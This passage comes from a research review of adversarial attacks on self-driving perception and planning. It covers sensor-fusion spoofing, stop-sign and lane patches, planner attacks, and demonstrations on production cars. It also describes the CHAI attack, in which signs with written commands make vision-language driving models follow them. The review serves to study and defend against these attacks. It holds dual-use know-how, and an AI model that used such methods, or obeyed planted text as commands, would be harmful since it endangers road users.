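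According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the frustum attack worked against all three fusion designs the team tested:

- In cascaded semantic fusion, one sensor's detections guide the search in the other's data.
- In integrated semantic fusion, the system detects objects with each sensor and then merges the results.
- In feature-level fusion, a network combines information from both sensors before it detects any objects.

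The attack also evaded both of Sun and colleagues' defences. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) suggests that cars may need cameras that measure depth, or data from nearby cars, to catch the error. A stereo camera could reveal that the distance is false, unless the attacker also misleads the camera, for example with stripes.

An attacker can fool both a camera and LiDAR with a single physical object, without using a laser. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues searched for three-dimensional shapes that both camera and LiDAR detectors would miss. The object's shape determines how it looks in the image and where the laser pulses reflect, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate two devices. A later study, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extended the idea to systems with radar. In tests with a real vehicle, cheap objects could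 continuously hide another vehicle from the combined camera, LiDAR and radar.

These results show that a second sensor doesn't remove the danger, though it may still reduce it. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in vehicles with several sensors, and it identified LiDAR as the critical sensor to protect. Sato and colleagues' 2025 crash test adds little evidence about fusion, because the vehicle relied on LiDAR to detect obstacles. The strongest evidence for fusion is also limited, because the simple attack that failed used at most 200 false points and newer equipment can inject thousands.

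Researchers have begun to design attacks that make different sensors agree on a false object. A review from April 2026, also titled *SoK*, combined false infrared light for the camera with false LiDAR points so that both sensors appeared to detect the same object. It tested the attack only in simulation, so it does not show that an attacker could keep the two signals aligned on a moving car.

*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes that the car monitor disagreement between its sensors and track objects separately for each sensor before merging the results. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR does not, the car can slow down without determining which sensor is wrong. But an attacker who only wants to stop traffic would then need to fool just one sensor.

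## Tests of the whole driving system in simulation and on model cars

To find out whether a detector's errors change what the car does, researchers have to run the detector together with the tracking, planning and control software. The most informative test is a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change the images it receives next. If the car drifts left, the next image shows the road from farther left, and the software may correct the error or make it worse. In an open-loop test, the software still makes decisions, but they don't affect the images it receives.

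### Stop signs in a system with separate modules

Until 2023, most researchers judged stop-sign attacks only by how often the detector missed the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks also make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three published attacks, which covered four object detectors. They filmed the signs from the driving lane of a real road, from 45 m down to 4 m away, and measured how often each detector found them in each 5 m stretch.

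The team entered these detection rates into SVL, a driving simulator that always has the sign's true position. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator deleted the sign from a random 60% of frames at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

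The detector version of RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, was the best attack by the usual measure, with a success rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2. But neither it nor any other attack made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The test had ten runs at each speed, so it could have missed an occasional failure. A car with a 10% chance of running the sign on each run would still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

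The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, five of them beyond 20 m, where YOLO v2 never found even a clean sign. Its miss rate for clean signs, averaged the same way, was 66.4%. Most of the apparent success therefore came from the detector's short range. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the clean one.

A pattern that Jia and colleagues published in 2022 made YOLO v5 miss the sign more often, but mostly at longer distances. Between 30 and 35 m, it cut the detection rate from 52.3% to 3.9%. Between 20 and 25 m, YOLO v5 still detected the altered sign in 88.2% of frames. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop under hard braking, so it detected the sign in time to stop.

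### Why an average miss rate is not enough

At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, the car needs about 15 m to stop under hard braking. It takes 2.2 seconds to drive from 45 m to 15 m from the sign, and a camera that takes 10 frames a second records about 22 frames in that time. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 70% of frames and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it misses the sign in all 22 frames is then

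0.7²² ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The attack can still work because Apollo's tracker accepts an object only after four detections in a row. With the same 70% miss rate, the chance of four consecutive detections somewhere in the 22 frames is only about 11%, so the tracker would probably never confirm the sign, even though the detector would almost certainly find it in at least one frame.

Real misses are spread unevenly. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, most occurred far from the sign, and the detector easily produced four detections in a row close to it. Neighbouring frames are also too alike to be independent, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. In an extreme case, an attack might work in every frame on 70% of drives and in no frame on the other 30%. The average miss rate would still be 70%, but the car would fail to see the sign on 70% of drives instead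 of 0.04%.

The simulation accounted for differences in distance, but within each 5 m stretch it deleted the sign from frames chosen at random. It may therefore have produced fewer long runs of misses than a real camera would, which would make the attacks look less dangerous than they are.

### SysAdv, an attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to the way a car approaches a sign by changing the search for a pattern in two ways.

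The first change concerns how large the sign appears. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = f × L / D,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car at constant speed covers the same distance between any two frames, so the sign looks small for most of the approach. The number of frames in which its width is close to s is proportional to 1/s². A width near 30 pixels is therefore about four times as common as one near 60. Earlier methods gave all sizes equal weight, which put too much emphasis on close views. SysAdv uses the 1/s² distribution.

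The second change limits the distances for which SysAdv optimises the pattern. It leaves out distances shorter than the braking distance, where a detection comes too late to stop the car before the line, and distances so long that the detector would miss even a clean sign. The table shows how often YOLO v5 found each printed sign.

| Distance | Clean sign | Pattern of Jia and colleagues | Same method with SysAdv |
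|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

With the SysAdv pattern, the simulated car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph and in eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph it always stopped, because it needs only about 10 m to stop and YOLO v5 detected the sign in nearly every frame between 10 and 15 m away. A smoother version of the pattern made the car run the sign in one of ten runs at 25 mph.

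Across three attacks, SysAdv raised the average violation rate from 0% to about 70%. This average includes only combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. Either of the two changes alone raised the rate to between 20% and 28%.

These results show that a component-level score can rank attacks in the wrong order. SysAdv's overall success rate against YOLO v5 was 62.3%, lower than the 71.2% for RP2 against YOLO v2, but only SysAdv made the car run the sign.

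The claim that earlier attacks are harmless also depends on how hard the car brakes. The main tests assumed a deceleration of about 6 m/s², close to emergency braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original pattern of Jia and colleagues made the car run the stop sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's. But a car that brakes this gently needs about 36 m to stop, and YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, so some of these failures might have happened without an attack.

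The claim also does not hold for pedestrians. Simulated runs with an older adversarial T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer from a detector, ended in collisions 47% of the time on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The published results include no runs with an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

All these attacks need white-box access to the detector, and the simulated car used only a camera. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the camera's pedestrian detections against LiDAR, which they expect would make attacks harder but not impossible.

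### Lane centring reacts faster

Lane-centring software estimates where the lane is and steers to keep the car in the middle. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues put adversarial patches on the road surface that made such software steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react, as Nguyen, Lee and Husain note in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

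The lane-centring results differ from the stop-sign results partly because the car has less time and space to correct an error. A tracker can keep track of a stop sign through several missed frames, and the car has the whole approach to detect it. A lane-centring system continually adjusts the steering as its estimate of the lane changes, and a car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has only 0.9 m on each side. If the patch turns the car 5° off course at 30 mph, the car moves sideways at about 1.2 m/s and reaches the lane marking in less than 0.8 seconds.

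### Patches against learned planners

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three end-to-end driving systems, in which a neural network plans the path from camera images. The systems came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. The researchers left the software unchanged and placed patches that resembled printed ones in the simulated town.

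Two of the systems, TCP and NEAT, can output waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach over the next few moments. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration. The third system, Rails, outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly. The attacker knew the weights of each network but not the rest of the software.

To stop a car, the team searched for a patch that would pull all the waypoints towards the car's current position or, with Rails, increase the braking command. This worked on all three systems. With TCP, the patch stopped the car in three repeated runs, but neither a patch of random noise nor an optimised patch that ignored how colours and sharpness change in the simulated camera image did so.

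The team also tried to steer TCP and NEAT into the oncoming lane on a straight road and to make them miss a right turn. The patches changed the planned direction, but the cars stayed on course. Both systems compare the planned direction with the next point on the GPS route and use the route's direction if the two differ too much. When the team switched off this rule in TCP, the attack succeeded. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the change.

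None of the rules that Wong and colleagues describe makes a car keep moving when the network outputs a stop command, which helps explain why the stopping attacks succeeded. On its own, the GPS rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but this result does not show how the car would behave in the others. Rails does not use GPS route points, and the team gives no steering results for it. All the experiments took place at two locations in one town.

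### Attacks that make the planner choose a dangerous path

Some recent planners start with a fixed list of possible paths. A network scores each path from the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack that tries to make a dangerous path score highest.

Choosing the path with the highest score is an all-or-nothing step that gives an attacker no gradient to follow. During the search, DERAIL replaces this step with an average of all the paths, weighted towards those with higher scores. It then uses PGD to push the average path towards faster forward motion, a larger sideways shift or abrupt braking. The perturbation changes only the front camera's images, and each pixel value changes by at most 8 levels out of 255.

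The gap between the best scores determines how easily the choice can change. Let m be the safe path's lead over a dangerous one, and suppose no score can change by more than L for each unit of change in the network's internal image features. The attacker gains most by lowering one score and raising the other, so the choice cannot change unless the features change by at least

m / (2L).

Bouzidi and colleagues say that a change larger than this is sufficient to switch the paths, but their argument shows only that it is necessary. A developer could use the formula to find a safe limit, but would need a reliable value of L, which is hard to obtain for a large network.

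The team tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real drives. The table shows how often the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault. The two tests used different sets of scenes, so each has its own collision rate without an attack.

| Planner | Possible paths | Digital test, no attack | Digital test, DERAIL | Patch test, no attack | Patch test, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
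| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

An older method, DP-Attacker, had the same perturbation budget but caused fewer collisions with every planner, between 7.5% and 30.8%. It is designed to increase the planner's training error, which doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous path. A test that uses only a general-purpose attack could therefore seriously underestimate the danger.

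The patch results are much weaker evidence. The team pasted each patch by computer onto a vehicle 5 to 10 m ahead, covering half the vehicle's height and half its width. They generally designed a patch for one recorded drive and tested it on the same drive, so the results don't show how well a patch would work on a new road.

The 100% success rate reported for the digital attack is also misleading, because Bouzidi and colleagues counted any drop in a planner's driving score as a success. By that standard, even random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, although they changed the collision rates by less than one percentage point.

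NAVSIM simulates how the car would follow the planner's chosen path for a short time, but it isn't a full closed-loop test because the planner receives no new images from the car's changed position and other road users don't react. In a real car, the planner would choose again moments later and might correct the error, unless the attack also worked on the new image.

Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a check between the planner and the controls that uses geometry instead of a learned score. It could, for example, reject paths that leave the road or cross an obstacle. The GPS rule in TCP served a similar purpose for steering. But such a check needs reliable information about obstacles, and if it uses the attacked camera, it can make the same mistake as the planner. Zhang, Keung and colleagues had already published UniAda in 2024, an attack on end-to-end driving systems that uses a single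 perturbation for many images and targets several goals at once.

### Camera interference during a complete drive

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on two systems that combine cameras with LiDAR, Transfuser and Interfuser. They altered only the camera images, in three ways:

- Blur imitated the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser.
- Coloured stripes imitated electromagnetic interference with the camera's electronics.
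- Small digital perturbations made false objects appear.

The CARLA driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 on the 1,130 m route. Blurring every frame reduced its score to 0.13, and blurring only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second, still reduced it to 36. The LiDAR data were intact in both attacks but did not prevent these drops.

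The other results are less consistent. With the strongest stripes in every frame, Transfuser completed only 0.26% of the route, but with the same stripes in every fourth frame it scored 100. Interfuser scored 74.24 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in three of the 18 attack settings. The scores appear to come from one drive per setting, and small differences in timing can decide whether a car meets another vehicle at a junction. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but many of the smaller differences could be chance.

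Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, likewise called AD², to recognise these attacks while the car is driving. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, which should show the same objects, and compares two successive frames, which should differ only slightly. It labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples, which came from a route not used in training, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card.

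However, the detector had trained on examples of all three attacks, the test images came from the same simulator, and the attacker did not try to evade it. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds. The team tested AD² only on recorded images, so it remains unknown whether a warning would have prevented any of the collisions.

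### Model cars and a full-size Audi

Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on a small robot car that used one camera to follow a track at 1 to 2 m/s. A neural network chose a point on the road ahead, and the car steered towards it. The team ran ten trials of each attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack.

In the test closest to a roadside attack, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. The average steering deviation was 0.27 in the car's own units, compared with 0.72 when the attacker overwrote the steering commands. The projector did not noticeably slow the software, so a monitor that tracks only processing time or frame rate would have missed the attack. Steering deviation doesn't show how often a full-size car would leave its lane.

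PGD caused a deviation of 0.42, but this figure is a poor measure of what an adversarial perturbation can do. The attack ran on the car's own computer and cut its frame rate by 68.5%, so the delay may have disturbed the steering. The stated settings also allowed pixel values to change by up to about 57 levels out of 255. PGD started at a random point within that range, and its ten steps together could change a pixel value by only a tenth of the limit, so most of the perturbation was random noise.

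In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi Q8 at three road junctions in Germany. Their networks predicted the car's path from 97 numbers, including its speed, the shape of the lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. Without an attack, the average error in the predicted path was below 0.08 m. Under PGD, the error at the end of the path reached about 8 m. The test was open-loop, meaning that the predictions never reached the car's controls.

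The attack changed the 97 numbers directly, which would require access to the car's computer. Each number could change by up to 0.05, regardless of its unit. That is 5 cm for a position in metres, but if road curvature is measured in the usual unit of 1/m, the same change could turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The large prediction errors are therefore not evidence that a small change to the camera image could have the same effect.

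| Study | Test | Closed-loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SVL simulator with measured detection rates | Yes, but the detector did not process new images |
| Wong and colleagues | Patches in CARLA | Yes |
| Sahu and colleagues | Altered camera images in CARLA | Yes for the attacks, no for the AD² detector |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Recorded scenes in NAVSIM | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Model car on a track | Yes |
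| Mohan and colleagues | Audi Q8 at real junctions | No |

### Driving models that read text

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process both images and text and can explain a driving decision in words. Because these models can read, an attacker may influence them with a written command instead of a pattern that exploits a detector's weights.

*CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) placed signs with misleading instructions in the camera's view and searched for wording and an appearance that made the model follow them. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about driving scenes and plans in language. DriveLM does not control any production car, so this figure is weak evidence about vehicles on the road today.

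A defence against small pixel changes would not address this weakness, because the model reads the sign correctly but wrongly treats the text as an instruction. Ignoring all text would also be unsafe, since a car has to follow temporary signs such as "Road closed" or "Use other lane". An independent check of the planned path could still prevent the car from driving towards a pedestrian, whatever a sign says.

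### What simulators leave out

Researchers can repeat dangerous situations in a simulator without hurting anyone, but simulators simplify the camera, the computer and the road. Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on their patches in CARLA because realistic daylight washed out the colours. A real patch would have to work in sunlight, shadow and rain. Wang and colleagues used detection rates from a real camera, but only from sunny days.

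Simulator tests can also leave out computing time. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, the simulator paused until the driving software responded, whereas a real car keeps moving while its software computes. A defence that works in such a simulator may therefore be too slow on the road, and an attack that increases the computing load may look less harmful than it is.

The simulated car may also have better information than a real one. The rule that protected TCP relies on GPS, which the attacker could not change in those tests. Tall buildings can disturb real GPS signals, and attackers can forge them.

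Other simplifications exaggerate the danger. The cars in these tests had no human supervisor, and most had no detailed map of traffic signs. Manufacturers may also use safety checks that research software lacks. The results therefore apply to the combination of software, sensors and road conditions in each test. A manufacturer needs to repeat the attacks with its complete system, then confirm on a closed track that the simulator predicts when the real car brakes and how far it leaves its lane.

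## Tests on cars already on sale, and the record of incidents

Outside researchers rarely see a car maker's software, but they can rent a car, put an altered sign in front of it and watch the dashboard. This tests every safeguard in the car, including those the maker has never described. But when an attack fails, the researchers usually can't tell which safeguard stopped it.

### Demonstrations on single cars, 2019 to 2020

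*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. The researchers printed altered speed limit signs without knowing anything about the car's network and reported that the signs consistently fooled it in real driving.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests of Tesla's driver-assistance system by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese internet company Tencent. Stickers on the road made Autopilot misjudge the lane and steer the car into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes. In its reply, Tesla did not address how long the driver has to do this, which may be less than a second. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work",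 the South China Morning Post reported.

The lab also used an adversarial image to switch on the car's automatic wipers. Tesla pointed out that the researchers had shown the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen. The researchers also steered the car with a gamepad, but they did this by hacking into its computer, without an adversarial example.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presented a much simpler attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read speed limits with a camera from the supplier Mobileye. The security company's researchers first put four stickers designed to fool their own classifier on a 35 mph sign, and the Mobileye camera read it as 85 mph. They then reduced the number of stickers until they needed only a 5 cm strip of black tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, to make the camera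 read 85.

One of the Teslas could set its cruise control to the speed on the sign, and it began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it reached that speed, but MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars had sped up by 50 mph. According to McAfee, the attack apparently worked only when the driver double-tapped the lever to turn on cruise control.

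According to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), Mobileye replied that the tape could fool a human driver too and that the camera was meant to assist a driver, not replace one; Tesla did not respond to questions. Neither company told McAfee of any plan to fix the existing cars. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not seem vulnerable, but McAfee tested it very little.

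Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, showed cars flat images of objects, which they called phantoms. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected on the road, and a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, reported a projected road sign as real. The team also hid a stop sign in an advertisement, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The paper reports success with a sign that appeared for only 125 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 m. In *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), the sign appeared for half a second on a 42-inch television used as a billboard on a campus road.

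The Tesla's other sensors should have found nothing solid where the phantom was. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the software, as a precaution, treats an object as real even if only the camera detects it. Such a rule leads to unnecessary braking. The team's defence uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image. In the team's tests, it identified 99.4% of phantoms without a false alarm.

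Mobileye told the researchers that there was no flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign. Tesla declined to comment because someone had changed the car's settings to enable an experimental stop-sign feature. This objection weakens the stop-sign result, since ordinary customers did not have that feature, but it does not apply to the projected pedestrian.

### Three published attacks on four recent cars

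Researchers rarely publish attacks that fail, so single demonstrations can't show how common the weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the same attacks on several cars, including the failures. Most of the team had also worked on the 2023 stop-sign simulation.

The four cars came from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the makers, the team calls them C1 to C4 and reveals only that they are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

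The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred to other networks in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, the 2022 pattern by Jia and colleagues, and SIB, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2019. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt each attack and checked it under the original conditions. RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in its original study, and Jia's pattern succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.8%. SIB did better than in its original study, succeeding 84.5% of the time, up from 60.5%.

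Without access to the cars' networks, Wang and colleagues designed each attack once against YOLO v5 and once against Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each kind of sign. They tested the cars on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving each one at 5 mph from about 50 m away past a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They did three runs for each pattern. The attack succeeded in a run if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, that is, before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

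All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The other two patterns, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original studies.

An attack's success on public networks was a poor guide to its success on these cars. Jia's pattern had the best transfer rate in its original study, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time, yet one version fooled C2 on every run. The same car recognised the 25 mph sign despite all six patterns, so a maker can't assume a result for one sign holds for another.

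Three runs are too few to measure a success rate. An attack that works on half of all drives would fail three times in a row 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues think a few more runs would be unlikely to change their results, because the car has several chances to detect the sign on each approach. They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. To get that figure, they counted the sales of all five possible brands, although they tested only four, and assumed that one model can represent every car its brand sells.

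### How a car's memory favours false signs

Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds after it disappears from view. To test whether these cars retain signs for longer, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then removed the sign. They drove past the sign's former position 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present after a minute and cleared it only once they had passed its position, which the team calls spatial memorization. C1 never retained the sign.

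| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid it, out of six | Still remembered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 | Yes |

Suppose a car with such a memory takes four seconds to reach a sign and needs one second to store it. Suppose also that a hiding attack and an appearing attack each fail for the first two seconds and work perfectly for the last two.

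| Time left before the sign | Hiding attack: detector output | Hiding attack: car's memory | Appearing attack: detector output | Appearing attack: car's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 seconds | Real sign | Real sign | Nothing | Empty |
| 3 to 2 seconds | Real sign | Real sign | Nothing | Empty |
| 2 to 1 seconds | Nothing | Real sign | False sign | False sign |
| 1 to 0 seconds | Nothing | Real sign | False sign | False sign |

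Both attacks succeed in 50% of frames. But on every such drive the car displays both the real sign and the false one, so the hiding attack never works and the appearing attack always does. The frame-based rate therefore overstates the hiding attack's success by 50 percentage points and understates the appearing attack's by the same amount.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let d be the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to store a detection. On the approach, the car has

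m = d / (v × t)

chances to store the sign. If an attack works with probability x at each chance, it succeeds on the following share of drives:

hiding attack: xᵐ

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds on 3.1% of drives and the appearing attack on 96.9%, each 46.9 points away from the frame-based rate of 50%. In their full version, Wang and colleagues let x vary with distance and prove that hiding a sign is never easier than making one appear if both attacks have the same frame-based rates.

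The formula exaggerates the effect of memory because it treats the chances as independent, although a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next.

It also shows a weakness in the car-park test. If the car can detect the sign from 30 m and stores it in 0.45 seconds, it has about 5 chances to store the sign at 30 mph but 30 at 5 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 59% of drives at 30 mph and only 4% at 5 mph. The low speed was necessary for safety, but it probably made the hiding attacks look weaker against C2, C3 and C4 than they would be in traffic.

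Memory can't explain every failure, however. C1 has no such memory, yet all six patterns failed on it, perhaps because they did not transfer to its network.

Wang and colleagues also printed stop signs with the three attacks and tested them outdoors on the networks the attacks were designed for. They compared the frame-based success rate with the rate their formula predicts for a car with memory, averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second.

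| Hiding attack | Success by frames | Predicted success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 scores so badly with memory because it hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 m but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 m. A late detection may still be useful for a dashboard that reminds the driver of a sign. But a car that brakes for stop signs by itself can't stop from 30 mph within 10 m, so the 6.6% understates the danger for such a car.

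SIB also has an appearing version, which makes the car detect a false sign. In the white-box test, it succeeded in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version. When the car's memory of signs is included, however, its predicted success rate is 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding version. Averaged over six other networks, the predicted rates were 64.2% for a false sign and 12.4% for a hidden one. A developer who ranked the two threats by frames would therefore prioritize hidden signs, even though the attack is predicted to succeed more often with false ones.

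A defence against hiding attacks only has to let the car detect the sign once, for long enough to store it, while a defence against false signs has to work every time the car could detect one. If an attack changes a sign's label, for example by making a stop sign read as a speed limit, the outcome depends on whether the car replaces a stored label with a new one. The attack has to work close to the sign if the car does replace it, and far from the sign otherwise. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars use.

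### Newer tests, and the lack of them on driverless taxis

In 2025, Ma and colleagues tested false signs on two production cars and succeeded in 97% of runs, which agrees with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. They put each sign on a poster, either in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign. After each run they drove away and made sure that the car's memory was clear, so that a leftover sign wouldn't count as a success in the next run. They tested only what the cars displayed, so the result doesn't show that either car would have braked.

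None of these tests involved a robotaxi. Researchers can rent a consumer car and take it to an empty car park, but testing a robotaxi on a closed site requires its operator's cooperation. Results from consumer cars are also a poor guide to robotaxis, which may check signs against a detailed map. By contrast, Wang and colleagues identified 13 car brands with sign reading, and the websites and manuals of 12 mention only a camera for this feature.

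Recent attacks on driving systems that read text have not been tested on cars in service either. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that the CHAI team tested its attack in simulations and on a miniature robot car. A sign with the word "Proceed" failed in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green. Ismail says the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles. He also argues that a car that misses an obscured stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake. This helps only if the other vehicle comes into view early enough.

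### The record of incidents

The car attacks described above were all tests by researchers, who warned the makers or controlled the site. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm from AI, has an entry on Autopilot, but it also describes a research test, Keen Security Lab's demonstration.

The US research organisation MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. It includes reported cases such as a fraud worth more than $77 million against a tax authority's face recognition. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* lists autonomous vehicles among the systems that ATLAS cases cover. But a case can be an experiment, as the Autopilot entry shows, so a car's presence in the catalogue is not evidence of a crime. MITRE keeps adding cases, and Cunningham (2026) describes the most recent expansion.

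These sources contain no confirmed case of a malicious adversarial attack on a car in traffic. They do not cover the crash and defect files of NHTSA, the National Transportation Safety Board or California's vehicle regulator, so a case could be recorded there.

Even a record with no known attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened, because an attack is easy to overlook. Nassi and colleagues point out that a projected phantom leaves no trace at the scene. Tape stays on the sign, but many people who saw McAfee's altered sign didn't realise that anyone had changed it. A crash investigator would have to suspect an attack, find the sign before someone cleans it and obtain the car's camera images. If the driver corrects the error in time, there may be no report. If investigators had a 1-in-20 chance of recognising each attack, they would have about a 60% chance of missing all of the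 first ten.

The lack of known cases is still some evidence that these attacks have rarely caused crashes. The McAfee attack needed only a strip of tape, and the vulnerable cameras stayed on the road after it was published. If many people had tried it and caused crashes, someone would probably have noticed. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of advanced threat research, told Beene in 2020 that such attacks were "quite improbable" until cars become truly autonomous. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research. However, Tesla has an interest in saying so and may not have been able to detect such cases.

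The Ben-Gurion team suggested extortion, terrorism and mischief as possible motives, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*. For most of these purposes, though, an attacker has simpler methods, such as removing a stop sign.

Perception failures without an attacker have already contributed to deaths. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S collided with a lorry that Autopilot had failed to recognise, and the Tesla's driver died. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla, Former Supplier Continue Their Vicious Public Row* (2016) describes the public dispute that followed. Mobileye, which supplied the camera, said it had warned Musk in 2015 that the system was not safe for hands-off driving. *PaniCar* (2025) deals with another everyday cause of perception errors, the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. If someone had deliberately hidden the lorry from the camera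 in 2016, the car might have behaved in exactly the same way, and investigators could have told the attack from an accident only by examining the lorry or the recorded images.

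## Face recognition, privacy and banking

Banks use face recognition to check who is opening an account or logging in, and a fraudster can supply the photographs.

### How software matches a face

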